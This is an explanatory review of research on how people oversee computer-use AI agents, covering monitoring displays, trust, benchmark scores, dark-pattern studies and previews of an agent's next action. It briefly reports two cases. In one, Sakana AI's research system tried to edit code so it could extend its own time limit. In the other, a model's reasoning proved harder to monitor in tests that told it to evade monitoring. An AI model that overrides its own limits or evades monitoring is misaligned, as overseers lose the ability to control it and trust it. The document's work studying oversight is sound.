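# Human oversight interfaces for computer-use agents: visibility, waiting and intervention

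## How a computer-use agent works and what overseeing one involves

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. Because it works through the same windows and web forms as a person, it can operate most software that its user can, including programs that have no programming interface. It can also make the same mistakes as a person, such as paying the wrong amount, deleting a folder or sending a message to the wrong address. Human oversight means supervising the agent so that someone notices such mistakes and deals with them, ideally before they do harm. Much of that work falls on the person who gave the agent the task, who may be an experienced programmer or someone who just wants to buy a museum ticket.

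### One task, step by step

In the museum example, the buyer types a request for two tickets for Saturday afternoon, costing no more than $60 in total. The agent's software takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it, along with the request and a record of what has happened so far, to a large language model that can read images. The model outputs an action, such as a click on Saturday in the booking calendar. Ordinary software performs the click, the page changes, and a new screenshot goes to the model. Each cycle of observing the screen, choosing an action and performing it is called a step.

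Buying the tickets might take a few dozen steps. Agents averaged roughly 30 steps per task on OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use whose typical task takes a person about two minutes, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which introduced a harder successor to the test.

Many of those steps call for judgement. The afternoon slots may be gone while 11:45 is still free. The site may offer a "flexible" ticket that costs more, or tick a donation box by default. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. The buyer lets the agent decide how to get what she wants, as well as do the clicking. They call the difference between what she requested and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The model can misread the goal when it makes a plan, and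 the plan can go wrong again when the agent carries it out on the actual website.

The buyer can follow the agent's work through a live view or a trace. A live view shows the agent's screen while it works. A trace is the record of the run that the product shows her, made up of the plan, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. Latency is the time she waits for a step, a reply or the finished task.

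She also has several chances to change the outcome. In plan review, she reads, edits or rejects the intended steps before the agent starts. At a checkpoint, the agent pauses so that she can check the work so far. An approval prompt is a request that she allow or refuse one specific action before it happens. It matters most before an irreversible action, one whose effect nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or effort, such as paying for non-refundable tickets. An intervention is anything she does to change the run, whether she refuses, corrects, pauses or stops. In a takeover, she controls the mouse and keyboard directly.

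### Supervisory control

People supervised automated systems long before language models existed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed a theory of supervisory control, in which people stop operating a process by hand and supervise an automated system that operates it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out the five functions that Sheridan gave the supervisor. She plans the task, teaches the machine the plan, monitors the machine as it acts, intervenes when she has to, and learns from the run how to do better next time. Teaching an agent means writing the prompt and choosing the settings. The museum buyer does all five in a small way by settling on Saturday, typing the request, glancing at the screen, unticking the donation box and remembering to mention donations in future.

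Baum and colleagues use the theory to argue that the focus of oversight has to move away from the middle of this sequence. The more automated a process is, the less anyone can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation, and attention drifts in any case. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she is effectively handling the correspondence herself again. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn too late that a student received something confidential. They propose that before the agent starts, she write down rules, constraints, values and the conditions for calling her in. Afterwards, she would inspect the logs and revise what she wrote. She could still intervene while the agent is running, but under conditions she had set in advance.

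This philosophical argument comes without user data, and its weak point is that it depends on how much a person can foresee. XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents on long tasks handled individual clicks well but dropped constraints stated in the instructions, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped verification. Suppose a friend emails halfway through the museum booking to say that her son is coming too, but the morning's instructions still call for two tickets. A rule about when to consult the buyer helps only if the agent reads the email and recognises that the rule applies, and the tested agents did both badly.

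### What overseers do, and what they need

What people do in practice is a separate matter from what theory recommends. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents in their professional work, 12 of them daily, and found at least four forms of oversight work:

- **A priori control:** the developer configures the agent before giving it a task. The museum buyer would be doing this if she gave the agent a payment card with a low limit.
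- **Co-planning:** the developer and the agent work out the steps together before the agent carries them out. Plan review is a simple version.
- **Real-time monitoring:** the developer follows the run and responds to it as it happens.
- **Post hoc review:** the developer checks the work after the run.

Half of the items on this list come before the agent does anything. Earlier research mostly described oversight as reacting during a run and evaluating after it. The finding therefore gives Baum and colleagues some empirical support, because these developers had already moved part of their effort to before the run, though they still monitored the agent.

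The developers also saved effort. They found code written by agents hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this efficient rather than perfect oversight. Someone buying tickets has no test suite, and the nearest equivalent is the confirmation email. The sample is also narrow. Thirteen of the 17 participants had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers expect people with less experience to find oversight harder, which seems likely, but interviews with experts cannot show what novices do instead.

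Passi, who worked on both studies, and Singh say an overseer needs four things to do this well: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails.

Knowledge means a realistic picture of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and which controls exist. A buyer who doesn't know that agents skip the final check has little reason to look at the date in the basket. Observation requires seeing enough of the agent's actions and understanding them, which better models do not automatically make easier. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly told the model to evade monitoring.

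A control has to keep working when it restricts what the agent is trying to do. Passi and Singh recount an episode from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system that automates scientific research. The team had set a time limit on experiments, but the limit was in code the system could reach. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments shorter.

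Passi and Singh mainly object that companies build for intervention and neglect the other three. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that they could interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. But a buyer who cannot tell that the agent has picked the wrong Saturday has no reason to stop it. She becomes what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", a person who is likely to be blamed for harm she could do little to prevent.

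Their remedy is deliberate friction, meaning points in a run where the person has to look and can object. They concede that an agent loses much of its practical value if users must review every action. The framework is based on fieldwork with a computational biology team that ran agents on laboratory tasks and examined the records afterwards, without watching continuously. The evidence for it is therefore stronger for review after a run than for live watching.

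### Trust and reliance

How closely someone supervises an agent depends partly on what they believe about it. Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do what they need in an uncertain situation. It differs from reliance, which is the person's behaviour in accepting the agent's work or leaving it unwatched.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A buyer who doubts that the agent will get the date right may still rely on it to book tickets while she sits in a meeting, because she has no time to book them herself. Another buyer may think the agent excellent but not rely on it, watching every click because the payment card belongs to her employer, whose rules require her to watch. A questionnaire about trust would therefore mispredict what either buyer does.

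Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's work when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. A buyer can fail at this by accepting tickets for the wrong day because the summary looked fine, or by cancelling a correct booking and doing it again by hand. Matching trust to the agent's real ability, which researchers call calibration, should help prevent both mistakes, but it may get harder as agents improve. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is usually right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and the remaining failures are harder to notice.

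### What agents can do in late 2026

Success rates from 2025 don't show how well current agents perform. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original OSWorld test. The research group Epoch AI explains that the test grades only the final state of the machine. This limitation matters for oversight because an agent can take unintended actions along the way without losing points.

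OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and strong agents need more than 250 steps for each. One task, an expense claim, requires the agent to extract amounts from messy receipts, trace the orders through email and bank records, respond to a new message that changes the job, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Graders check about 27 items per task on average. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page distinguishes the share of tasks in which the agent gets every item right from a partial score, which is the average fraction of items it gets right per task.

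| Model | Test | Finished in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | – | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | – | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | – | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | – | 87.2% |
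| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | – | 89.3% |

The Opus 4.8 figures come from the June paper, and the Opus 5 figures come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. OpenAI published the 72.6%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the scores on the revised test. GPT-6 Astra gained seven points between the two versions of the test, so part of the rise in scores down the table reflects differences in the test and how the companies ran it. The newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the first to November 9. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the second on November 17 with upgrades to computer use.

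An agent with a partial score of 89.3% completes at most 89.3% of its tasks in full, and probably a good deal fewer, given the 33-point gap between Opus 5's partial score and its full-completion rate. Since a completed task earns full credit, the rest of the partial score must come from failed runs. These earned on average about 43% of the available credit for Opus 4.8 and about 60% for Opus 5. Failures have therefore become rarer, but they also look more like successes. A reviewer can easily spot an expense claim that stops halfway, but is much more likely to approve one that lacks only a correction from a late email.

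Agents have also become faster. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) called them practically unusable because they could take tens of minutes over tasks that people finish in a few. OpenAI's simulations put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with roughly 75 for its predecessor. That is still a long time for someone to watch an agent work, but it is probably faster than a skilled person would be. The comparison is inexact because the human median covers the full set of tasks and OpenAI's figure covers only the offline ones.

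Consumer agents of early 2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, worked in a browser window that the user could watch. They promised that the user could take over at any point, which made most sense if the user was watching. By 2026 companies were selling agents that keep working while the user is away. Anthropic advertises Claude Fable 5.2 for engineering problems that run for days, with hundreds of subordinate agents. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can send the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where it can and waits for an answer before making consequential decisions.

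Software has also taken over some of the monitoring. OpenAI runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. When its safety checks pause a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the work continues, possibly after spending half an hour on something else.

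## What people see and miss when they watch the agent's screen

Suppose the museum buyer decides to watch the booking after all. In many agent products, she would see a written account of the agent's actions and the agent's browser side by side. In the main experiment on this layout, people fell for fewer tricks on websites when they watched an agent than when they worked alone, but they also noticed fewer of the tricks.

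### The split screen

Microsoft Research built Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype, for researchers to study how people oversee agents (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025). A panel on the far left lists the user's tasks, with a red dot beside any that needs her input. The rest of the window shows one task. The left half has the plan, text updates on the agent's actions and a message box, and the right half has a live view of the browser that the agent controls.

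The user can edit the plan and must accept it before the agent starts. During the run, each item in the plan becomes a banner with the agent's actions listed beneath it. When the agent finishes an item, its banner collapses to keep the text from filling the window, and a progress bar shows how many items are finished. In the live view, animations show where the agent is about to act. The user can pause the agent at any point or take over by clicking in the browser.

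A component called the action guard decides when the agent should stop for approval. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers an approval prompt, and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask. After the run, the user can reopen the banners, ask follow-up questions and save the plan for next time.

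The progress bar is coarse. On three of the four benchmarks the team ran, the median plan had only two items. For a typical task, the bar would therefore go from zero to half to done, however many clicks the agent made in between.

From the text, the buyer can learn what the agent is trying to do, its stated reason for picking the 11:45 slot, and what it did outside the browser, such as running code or reading a file. But this is the agent's own account, which may leave things out or disagree with the screen. The live view is better evidence of where the booking stands. She can check the date in the basket and spot the ticked donation box if the agent has scrolled to them and she looks before the page changes. She can't see why the agent clicked, what is below the edge of the window, or which tickets were on a page the agent never opened.

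Some failures don't appear on the screen. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), more than a thousand people compared recordings of agents at work. One agent, CoAct-1, could write code and call other software as well as click. On everyday tasks it often chose the wrong tool, and the recordings didn't show the resulting errors.

### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

Websites sometimes use dark patterns, layouts or wording that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The museum's pre-ticked donation box is a mild example. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, to test whether overseeing an agent protects people from these designs.

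Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks and conditions. They didn't tell participants that the study was about deception. Overseers saw the agent's written plan beside a recorded video of its run, and they could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

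The table shows the share of people who avoided each of eight traps. The last column comes from an earlier phase, when the team ran Operator through the same sites with nobody overseeing it.

| Trap | What the website did | Alone | Overseeing | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick question | Worded a data-sharing checkbox with several negatives | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Bad defaults | Pre-ticked a box agreeing to share data for advertising | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
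| Forced disclosure | Made data sharing a condition of subscribing | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Hidden information | Put a data-sharing clause deep in scrolling terms | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced registration | Demanded an account before the user could comment | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Added item | Slipped an extra product into the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided |
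| Disguised advert | Made adverts look like search results | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
| Social proof | Labelled a product "300+ bought in past month" | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided |

On the other eight designs, which included countdown timers and guilt-inducing buttons, overseers always avoided the trap, and people working alone avoided it between 83% and 100% of the time. Tang and colleagues count 14 of the 16 designs in favour of oversight, but four of those were ties at 100%. Avoidance was higher with oversight on ten designs and lower on two.

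The groups were also small. The percentages are consistent with ten to twelve people per group, so the fall on forced registration is the difference between four people out of ten and three out of twelve. The fall on social proof is a difference of one person. The gain on bad defaults, from four out of twelve to eight out of ten, is harder to attribute to chance.

The agent probably accounts for some of the gain. The researchers chose Operator because it was the most robust of the six agents they tested. By itself it avoided 11 of the traps. If the videos showed it behaving as it had in the earlier phase, an overseer could score 100% on the added item in those 11 by doing nothing. On the other five traps, Operator stopped to ask the user, so they are a better test of what the person contributes. Overseers did better than people working alone on four of these five, but they also got their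 five lowest scores there, ranging from 25% to 82%.

### Avoiding more while noticing less

Overseers often avoided a trap by ending the task, which counted as avoiding it whether or not they had seen the trap. Many ended the task as soon as the agent did something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling to the end.

The low scores on the forced registration, forced disclosure and hidden information traps are hard to interpret because participants could succeed only by giving up the task. Someone who wants to comment under a video and doesn't mind opening an account loses little by registering, but the study counts her as having failed. Participants often described compulsory registration as normal, so an overseer who let the agent register may have seen the form and had no objection.

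Participants reported seeing deceptive design less often when they oversaw the agent than when they worked alone. After each task, they read a definition of deceptive design and answered whether they had seen any. They answered no 66% of the time after overseeing and 59% after working alone. With 22 people doing eight tasks in each condition, the difference is about a dozen answers out of 176, which is weak evidence by itself.

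In interviews, several overseers said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. "I did not even see other ones," said one. Two inspected only the browser tab that the agent had opened. Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but later went back to the website and decided that the bags might be too small. When the researchers coded people's explanations for avoiding traps, they found 17 instances in which overseers hadn't noticed the trap because of the video's pace or the limited view. Among people working alone, they found 22 instances in which people recognised that the website was trying to deceive them.

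Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, in which the overseer's attention narrows to the path the agent has chosen and she loses track of the rest of the page. Some of what overseers missed was harmless, such as a false "only 2 left" label on a product the agent wasn't buying. The loss mattered more with the bin bags, because the overseer could judge whether the agent was buying its chosen product correctly but had no basis for judging whether it was the right product. Similarly, the museum buyer might confirm that the agent has picked Saturday and never learn that the museum sells a cheaper family ticket.

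### Dividing attention between the panes

The split screen may add to the problem. Eight of Tang and colleagues' participants described switching between the text and the video, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen said they had to work out for themselves why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had bought the cheapest product and asked the researcher whether that was correct. Interpreting the agent took effort that people could otherwise have put into examining the website.

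The study recommends putting the agent's reasons and actions on the web page itself, with highlights and a compact timeline. This seems sensible, but the study didn't test it. Every overseer used the split screen, so the results can't separate the difficulty of having two panes from the difficulty of following a fast video.

Mozannar and colleagues saw similar complaints when 12 people used Magentic-UI for an hour. Each person supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing prices for an aquarium. Participants used both text and images to check the agent's work, but more preferred the images. Some found the reasoning wordy and the screenshots repetitive, and one found it jarring to switch between the text and the browser. Another suggested putting a label of two or three words beside the cursor so that users could see what the agent was doing without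 looking away.

Participants didn't always intervene when they noticed a problem. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. A display that made the problem easier to see would not have helped, because the participant had already seen it.

### What recorded video leaves untested

Tang and colleagues used recorded video, which spared participants long waits and removed variation between runs of the agent. But participants couldn't do most of what a live overseer can, such as untick a box, correct the agent or take over the browser. They could refuse only by skipping the rest of the task. They lost nothing by skipping, because the agent was shopping for a fictional person. A real buyer would lose her tickets, so she would probably be slower to give up, although she could also untick the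 donation box herself and carry on.

Nobody in the study had to sit through a slow run or come back to one after doing something else. Participants were probably also more suspicious than ordinary users, because the first questionnaire revealed what the researchers were interested in and each person still had 15 tasks left.

Even the tunnelling may be partly due to the video, since people can't examine a product that never appears in it. But a live view has the same limitation while the agent controls the browser, so the tunnelling seems likely to occur in real use too. The avoidance rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend heavily on how readily people abandon a task.

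### What first-time users make of the display

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use live agents for the first time. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal development. The participants used Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent. Manus gave about 40% of the window to a chat with a detailed log and another 40% to a live view. Operator showed a small preview of its browser inside the chat, and the user could enlarge it.

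Users of Manus complained that the log was too long and grew too fast. Milestones were hard to find among paragraphs that all looked alike. One participant couldn't tell whether entries such as "clicking element" were jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong.

Across the two products, 14 of the 31 participants met at least one operational error. When Operator hit an error, it generally froze without showing a message, and many users didn't realise that it had failed. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and tried rewording their requests until the interviewer stepped in. The live view was little help because a motionless page looks the same whether the agent is thinking, waiting for the website or stuck.

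Participants still liked the products, giving them average scores of 69 to 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, depending on the agent and task. Many of these users could not tell when their agent had stopped working, so a high usability score is poor evidence that people can oversee an agent.

Shome and colleagues sort the difficulties into five barriers:

- Users couldn't predict what the agents were able to do.
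- The agents required trust before users had seen evidence of competence or security.
- The products didn't accommodate different ways of working with an agent.
- Communicating with the agents took too much effort, both in writing requests and in making sense of the output.
- The agents failed to recognise their own limits and mistakes.

People also differed in how much they wanted to see. Some ignored the intermediate output and cared only about the result. Others enjoyed following the agent's reasoning but couldn't keep up with it, and others found the stream of text exhausting. One participant wondered whether the log was slowing the agent down and wanted to be able to switch it off.

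### What people ask to see and what they reward

More experienced users want the agent's work to be visible, but don't intend to watch all of it. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) began with a review of nine agents and interviews with eight specialists in design and AI. These produced 21 design considerations in four groups: how users make requests, how the agent's activity is explained, how users keep control, and what users understand about the agent's abilities and risks.

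They then tested the list with 20 people who believed they were using an agent, when a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. The tasks involved booking a holiday home or shopping online, and the researcher deliberately got stuck in a loop on one task and chose a wrong option on another.

Participants said that the agent's actions should always be visible on the screen. Seeing the cursor helped them follow the work and gave them a sense of control. It could also show how thorough the agent had been. One participant said she could tell from the scrolling if it had looked at only six rental homes. But they also said that watching everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. For times when they were busy elsewhere, they asked for indicators of progress, duration and whether each part had succeeded.

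Participants wanted explanations for some actions but not others. One did not want to read that the agent was clicking the only button on the page, but wanted to see its reasoning whenever it had to make a decision. Another wanted a short summary by default and more detail on request. People also wanted more explanation when a task was risky or the website was unfamiliar. For example, someone registering a bus card for the first time might want to go through it step by step, even though it involves little money.

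These are stated preferences, and Cheng and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, recruited every participant from inside the company. A human playing the agent also can't reproduce a real agent's delays. The researchers decline to recommend any particular design.

Wang and colleagues collected votes that show more broadly how people judge what they see. Users made up their own tasks, and two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual computers. The users then watched the recordings side by side, chose the better agent and marked whether each agent had succeeded. The researchers kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 users, covering 12 agents.

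Correct results mattered most to voters. When both agents had succeeded, neither the number of steps nor the speed consistently affected the vote. But in a closer study of 100 selected cases, people sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made partial progress or tried to recover from its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions had the highest win rates. Because the researchers selected the 100 cases, these cases don't show how often a good process outweighs a bad result.

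It is reasonable to consider how well an agent worked when choosing which one to use again, but riskier to rely on this when deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work. Someone buying museum tickets may gain confidence in an agent when she sees it correct a wrong date, and the agent may then pay for the wrong number of tickets.

### How much detail to show

A live display should show little by default and more when the agent makes a choice. The default view should show the current plan step, the progress so far and whether the agent is working, waiting for the user or stuck. A clear signal that the agent is stuck would have helped Operator's first-time users more than a longer log. A few words beside the cursor can describe ordinary actions without making the user look away from the page.

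When the agent chooses between real alternatives, the display should expand to show the options it considered and its reason for picking one. If the museum has no afternoon slots left, the buyer needs to see the 11:45 slot next to the other times and dates the agent checked. Showing alternatives is also the most promising remedy for tunnelling, since more detail about the agent's clicks would only describe the path the overseer is already following. Tang and colleagues suggest marking which parts of a page the agent has read and flagging features such as pre-ticked boxes.

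An agent may not recognise that it has made a choice. If it overlooks a pre-ticked donation box, it won't highlight the box for the buyer either. Ordinary software could cover some of these cases by marking every pre-ticked box and every change in the total price. Detecting that the agent had ignored a cheaper ticket on another page would be much harder.

None of these studies measured how many errors people caught when shown different amounts of detail, so the evidence for a sparse display is mainly interviews and complaints. The full log should stay one click away for users who enjoy reading it and for anyone who has seen something odd and wants to know how it happened.

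## Showing the next action before it happens

A live view mostly shows the museum buyer what the agent has just done. If she notices the wrong date only after the agent has clicked it, someone has to undo the click, and a click on "Pay now" may be impossible to undo. A second or two of warning would let her stop the agent first. Roboticists have studied how to give such warnings, because a person standing beside a robot arm needs to know where it will go next. Some of their methods have counterparts on a screen, where an interface can also easily label whatever the agent is about to click.

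### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as predictable when it matches what an observer expects of a robot whose goal she knows. For example, if a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups, an observer who knows which one expects the arm to go straight there. Motion is legible when an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement so far.

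A straight reach is predictable, but it isn't very legible if the cups are close together, because the first half could lead to either one. If the arm swings out to the right, the observer can rule out the left cup sooner, though the detour will look odd to anyone who already knows the goal. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

Their mathematical model assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently. A path that would be a wasteful way to reach the left cup is therefore evidence for the right one. If both cups seem equally likely at the start, the observer's probability for the right cup is:

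P(right | path so far) = e^(−R) / (e^(−R) + e^(−L))

R is the cost the arm will have wasted if it is going to the right cup and takes the most efficient route from its current position. L is the same quantity for the left cup. Suppose R is 0.5 and L is 1.35 early in a curved reach. Then exp(−R) is about 0.61 and exp(−L) is about 0.26, so the probability that the arm is going to the right cup is about 0.61 / 0.87, or 0.70.

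Legibility is the average of this probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = sum of (weight × P(true goal | path so far)) / sum of weights

The table applies this to two reaches for the right cup, using invented numbers.

| Moment | Weight | Straight reach | Curved reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
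| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| **Legibility** | | **0.60** | **0.80** |

By the end, the observer is almost certain in both cases. The curved reach scores higher because she could have acted on a good guess much earlier.

Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) used a program to search for the most legible path within a limit on how far it could stray from what people expect. Novice users found the robot's goal easier to infer when the motion stayed within that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the goal. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that such motion improved performance and increased people's trust and comfort.

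### Forethought before an action

Robots often stand still while they compute a movement and then start suddenly. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) reports that even robotics researchers have mistaken a planning robot for an idle one and narrowly avoided its arm. Film animators' standard remedy is to have a character look at something or shift its weight before acting.

Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made short clips of a robot called PR2 in four scenes: opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering someone into a room, and asking for help plugging itself in. In one version of each scene, the robot showed forethought. Before it acted, it looked where it was about to turn, shifted slightly forwards or back, and raised or lowered its torso. At the door, it looked around the handle and scratched its head. In the other version, it made only the movements the task required. The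 researchers showed the clips online to 273 people. Each person saw forethought in all four scenes or in none.

Before seeing how each scene ended, viewers wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do. When the robot showed forethought, there was no significant difference in how many viewers got it right, but they were more confident in their answers, averaging 5.69 out of 7 compared with 5.20 when it didn't. They also found the robot more appealing and approachable when it showed forethought.

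The accuracy measure was crude. An answer counted as correct only if it contained one of two verbs. For the ushering scene these were "direct" and "greet", so someone who wrote that the robot was showing a visitor in would have been marked wrong. Only 29% got that scene right, compared with 84% for the door. Viewers could also replay the clips, so the experiment couldn't test whether forethought helped them understand sooner, which is the main purpose of legible motion. Forethought may therefore be more informative than the result suggests. But extra confidence without extra accuracy is bad for oversight, because a buyer who feels sure of the agent's next move has less reason to check it.

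### Showing a failed attempt

A machine that simply stops gives an observer little information, as first-time users of Operator found when it froze. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) looked for movements that would show both what a stuck robot was trying to do and why it couldn't.

The method starts when the robot's hand can't move any further, for example because it has gripped a cup that is too heavy to lift. A program then keeps the hand in place and searches for a smooth, collision-free movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base imitate what the hand would have done if the task had succeeded. The elbow rises when the cup is too heavy, for instance, and the whole robot edges forward when a shelf won't move. The robot then returns to its earlier position and repeats the attempt twice.

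In the main study, 120 people recruited online watched videos of one of five such tasks. Half saw these attempts, and the other half saw the robot fail in the ordinary way, repeatedly backing off and returning to the point where it got stuck. When choosing the robot's goal from four options, 95% of the people who saw the attempts were right, compared with 60% of the others. Those who saw the attempts also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five options, with an average rank of 2.0 compared with 3.0. The goal most needed explaining in the two pushing tasks, because in a lifting task the robot's hand around a cup already suggests what it is trying to do.

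Kwon and colleagues chose the timing in two smaller tests with 60 people each. A fast attempt followed by a slower return got the best ratings, and 58% of people ranked it first among three timings. Three repetitions worked better than one. However, people in the timing test already knew the robot's goal and why it had failed, so they were judging which movement expressed these best. A different movement may be better at helping people work out the goal and the failure for themselves. Neither test covered hesitation, one of the things Takayama and colleagues had said they wanted to animate next.

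A computer-use agent can get stuck in a similar way by repeatedly clicking "Continue" on a form that the website won't accept. To someone watching, this looks much like the ordinary failing robot. A label such as "Trying to continue, but the site wants a phone number" could tell them both the goal and the obstacle. Users in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) asked for something close to this. They wanted agents to show humility, state how certain they were and explain their decisions. But the robot method only begins once the robot has detected that it can't proceed, so it wouldn't help when an agent wrongly registers the form as submitted.

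### Pointers, highlights and labels

Interface designers use the term feedforward for cues that show the possible outcome of an action before it happens. For an agent's click, the simplest cue is a pointer that visibly travels to its target. The robot results don't transfer easily to this cue. A web page may have dozens of buttons and links close together, so a curved path that helps a viewer rule out one may suggest another. Software can also place the pointer on a button without moving it across the screen, and a keyboard shortcut involves no pointer path.

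Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, tested a moving cursor in a text editor where an AI suggested changes. One version offered suggestions when the writer asked for them. The second offered them unprompted while the writer worked, and they appeared instantly. The third also offered them unprompted, but a visible cursor moved to the relevant passage, highlighted it and typed the suggestion one character at a time. Forty-eight people wrote an essay, 16 with each version, and then briefly tried the other two.

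In interviews, people said the cursor helped them see where the AI was working. One used it to decide which section to keep writing. But it also distracted people, and one stopped mid-sentence to see what would happen next. On a questionnaire about the AI as a partner, the unprompted version scored 64.7 without the cursor and 77.4 with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). The version that waited for a request scored 76.3, so the cursor may only have offset the annoyance of unprompted suggestions. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could predict an edit. The distraction might matter less to an overseer, who has no essay to write and is watching the agent on purpose.

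In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with ten professional designers. The agent worked inside Figma, a design program, where a small character showed where it was making changes and short messages described its progress. All ten designers said they could anticipate the agent's next steps. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Five noticed before the agent finished that it had misunderstood the task.

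There was no version without the character, so the designers may have relied on the messages or the half-built page. A booking site offers similar clues, since a payment form usually follows a choice of date. But the buyer can't tell from the order of the forms which date the agent is about to choose.

A highlight or label can show the agent's next action before it happens. In the legibility model, a label reading "Saturday, 11:45" brings the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal close to 1 before anything moves, provided that she reads it and it is accurate, and no pointer path could do better. Magentic-UI's animations already mark where the agent is about to act. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of preview: a mark on the element that the agent will click and a text description.

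The label is probably easier to follow if it appears near the cursor. Software tutorials often show clicks and key presses as text in a corner of the screen, which *AutoCue* (2026) describes as hard to follow because the text is so far from the cursor. Tutorials also commonly draw a circle around the cursor at the moment of the click. That timing is fine for someone learning a program, but someone who may want to prevent the click needs to see the circle earlier.

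*Preview, Accept or Discard?* (2025) describes a system that predicts the user's own next click and draws a curved line from the cursor to the predicted button. It clicks only if the user accepts. An agent could draw the same line before its own clicks, but if the buyer had to accept each one, they would have to approve every click. An agent could also show when it is unsure. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) covers displays for augmented-reality headsets that mark several possible targets before the user settles on one. If an agent can't tell which of two "Continue" buttons belongs to the ticket form, outlining both would give the buyer more information than highlighting one.

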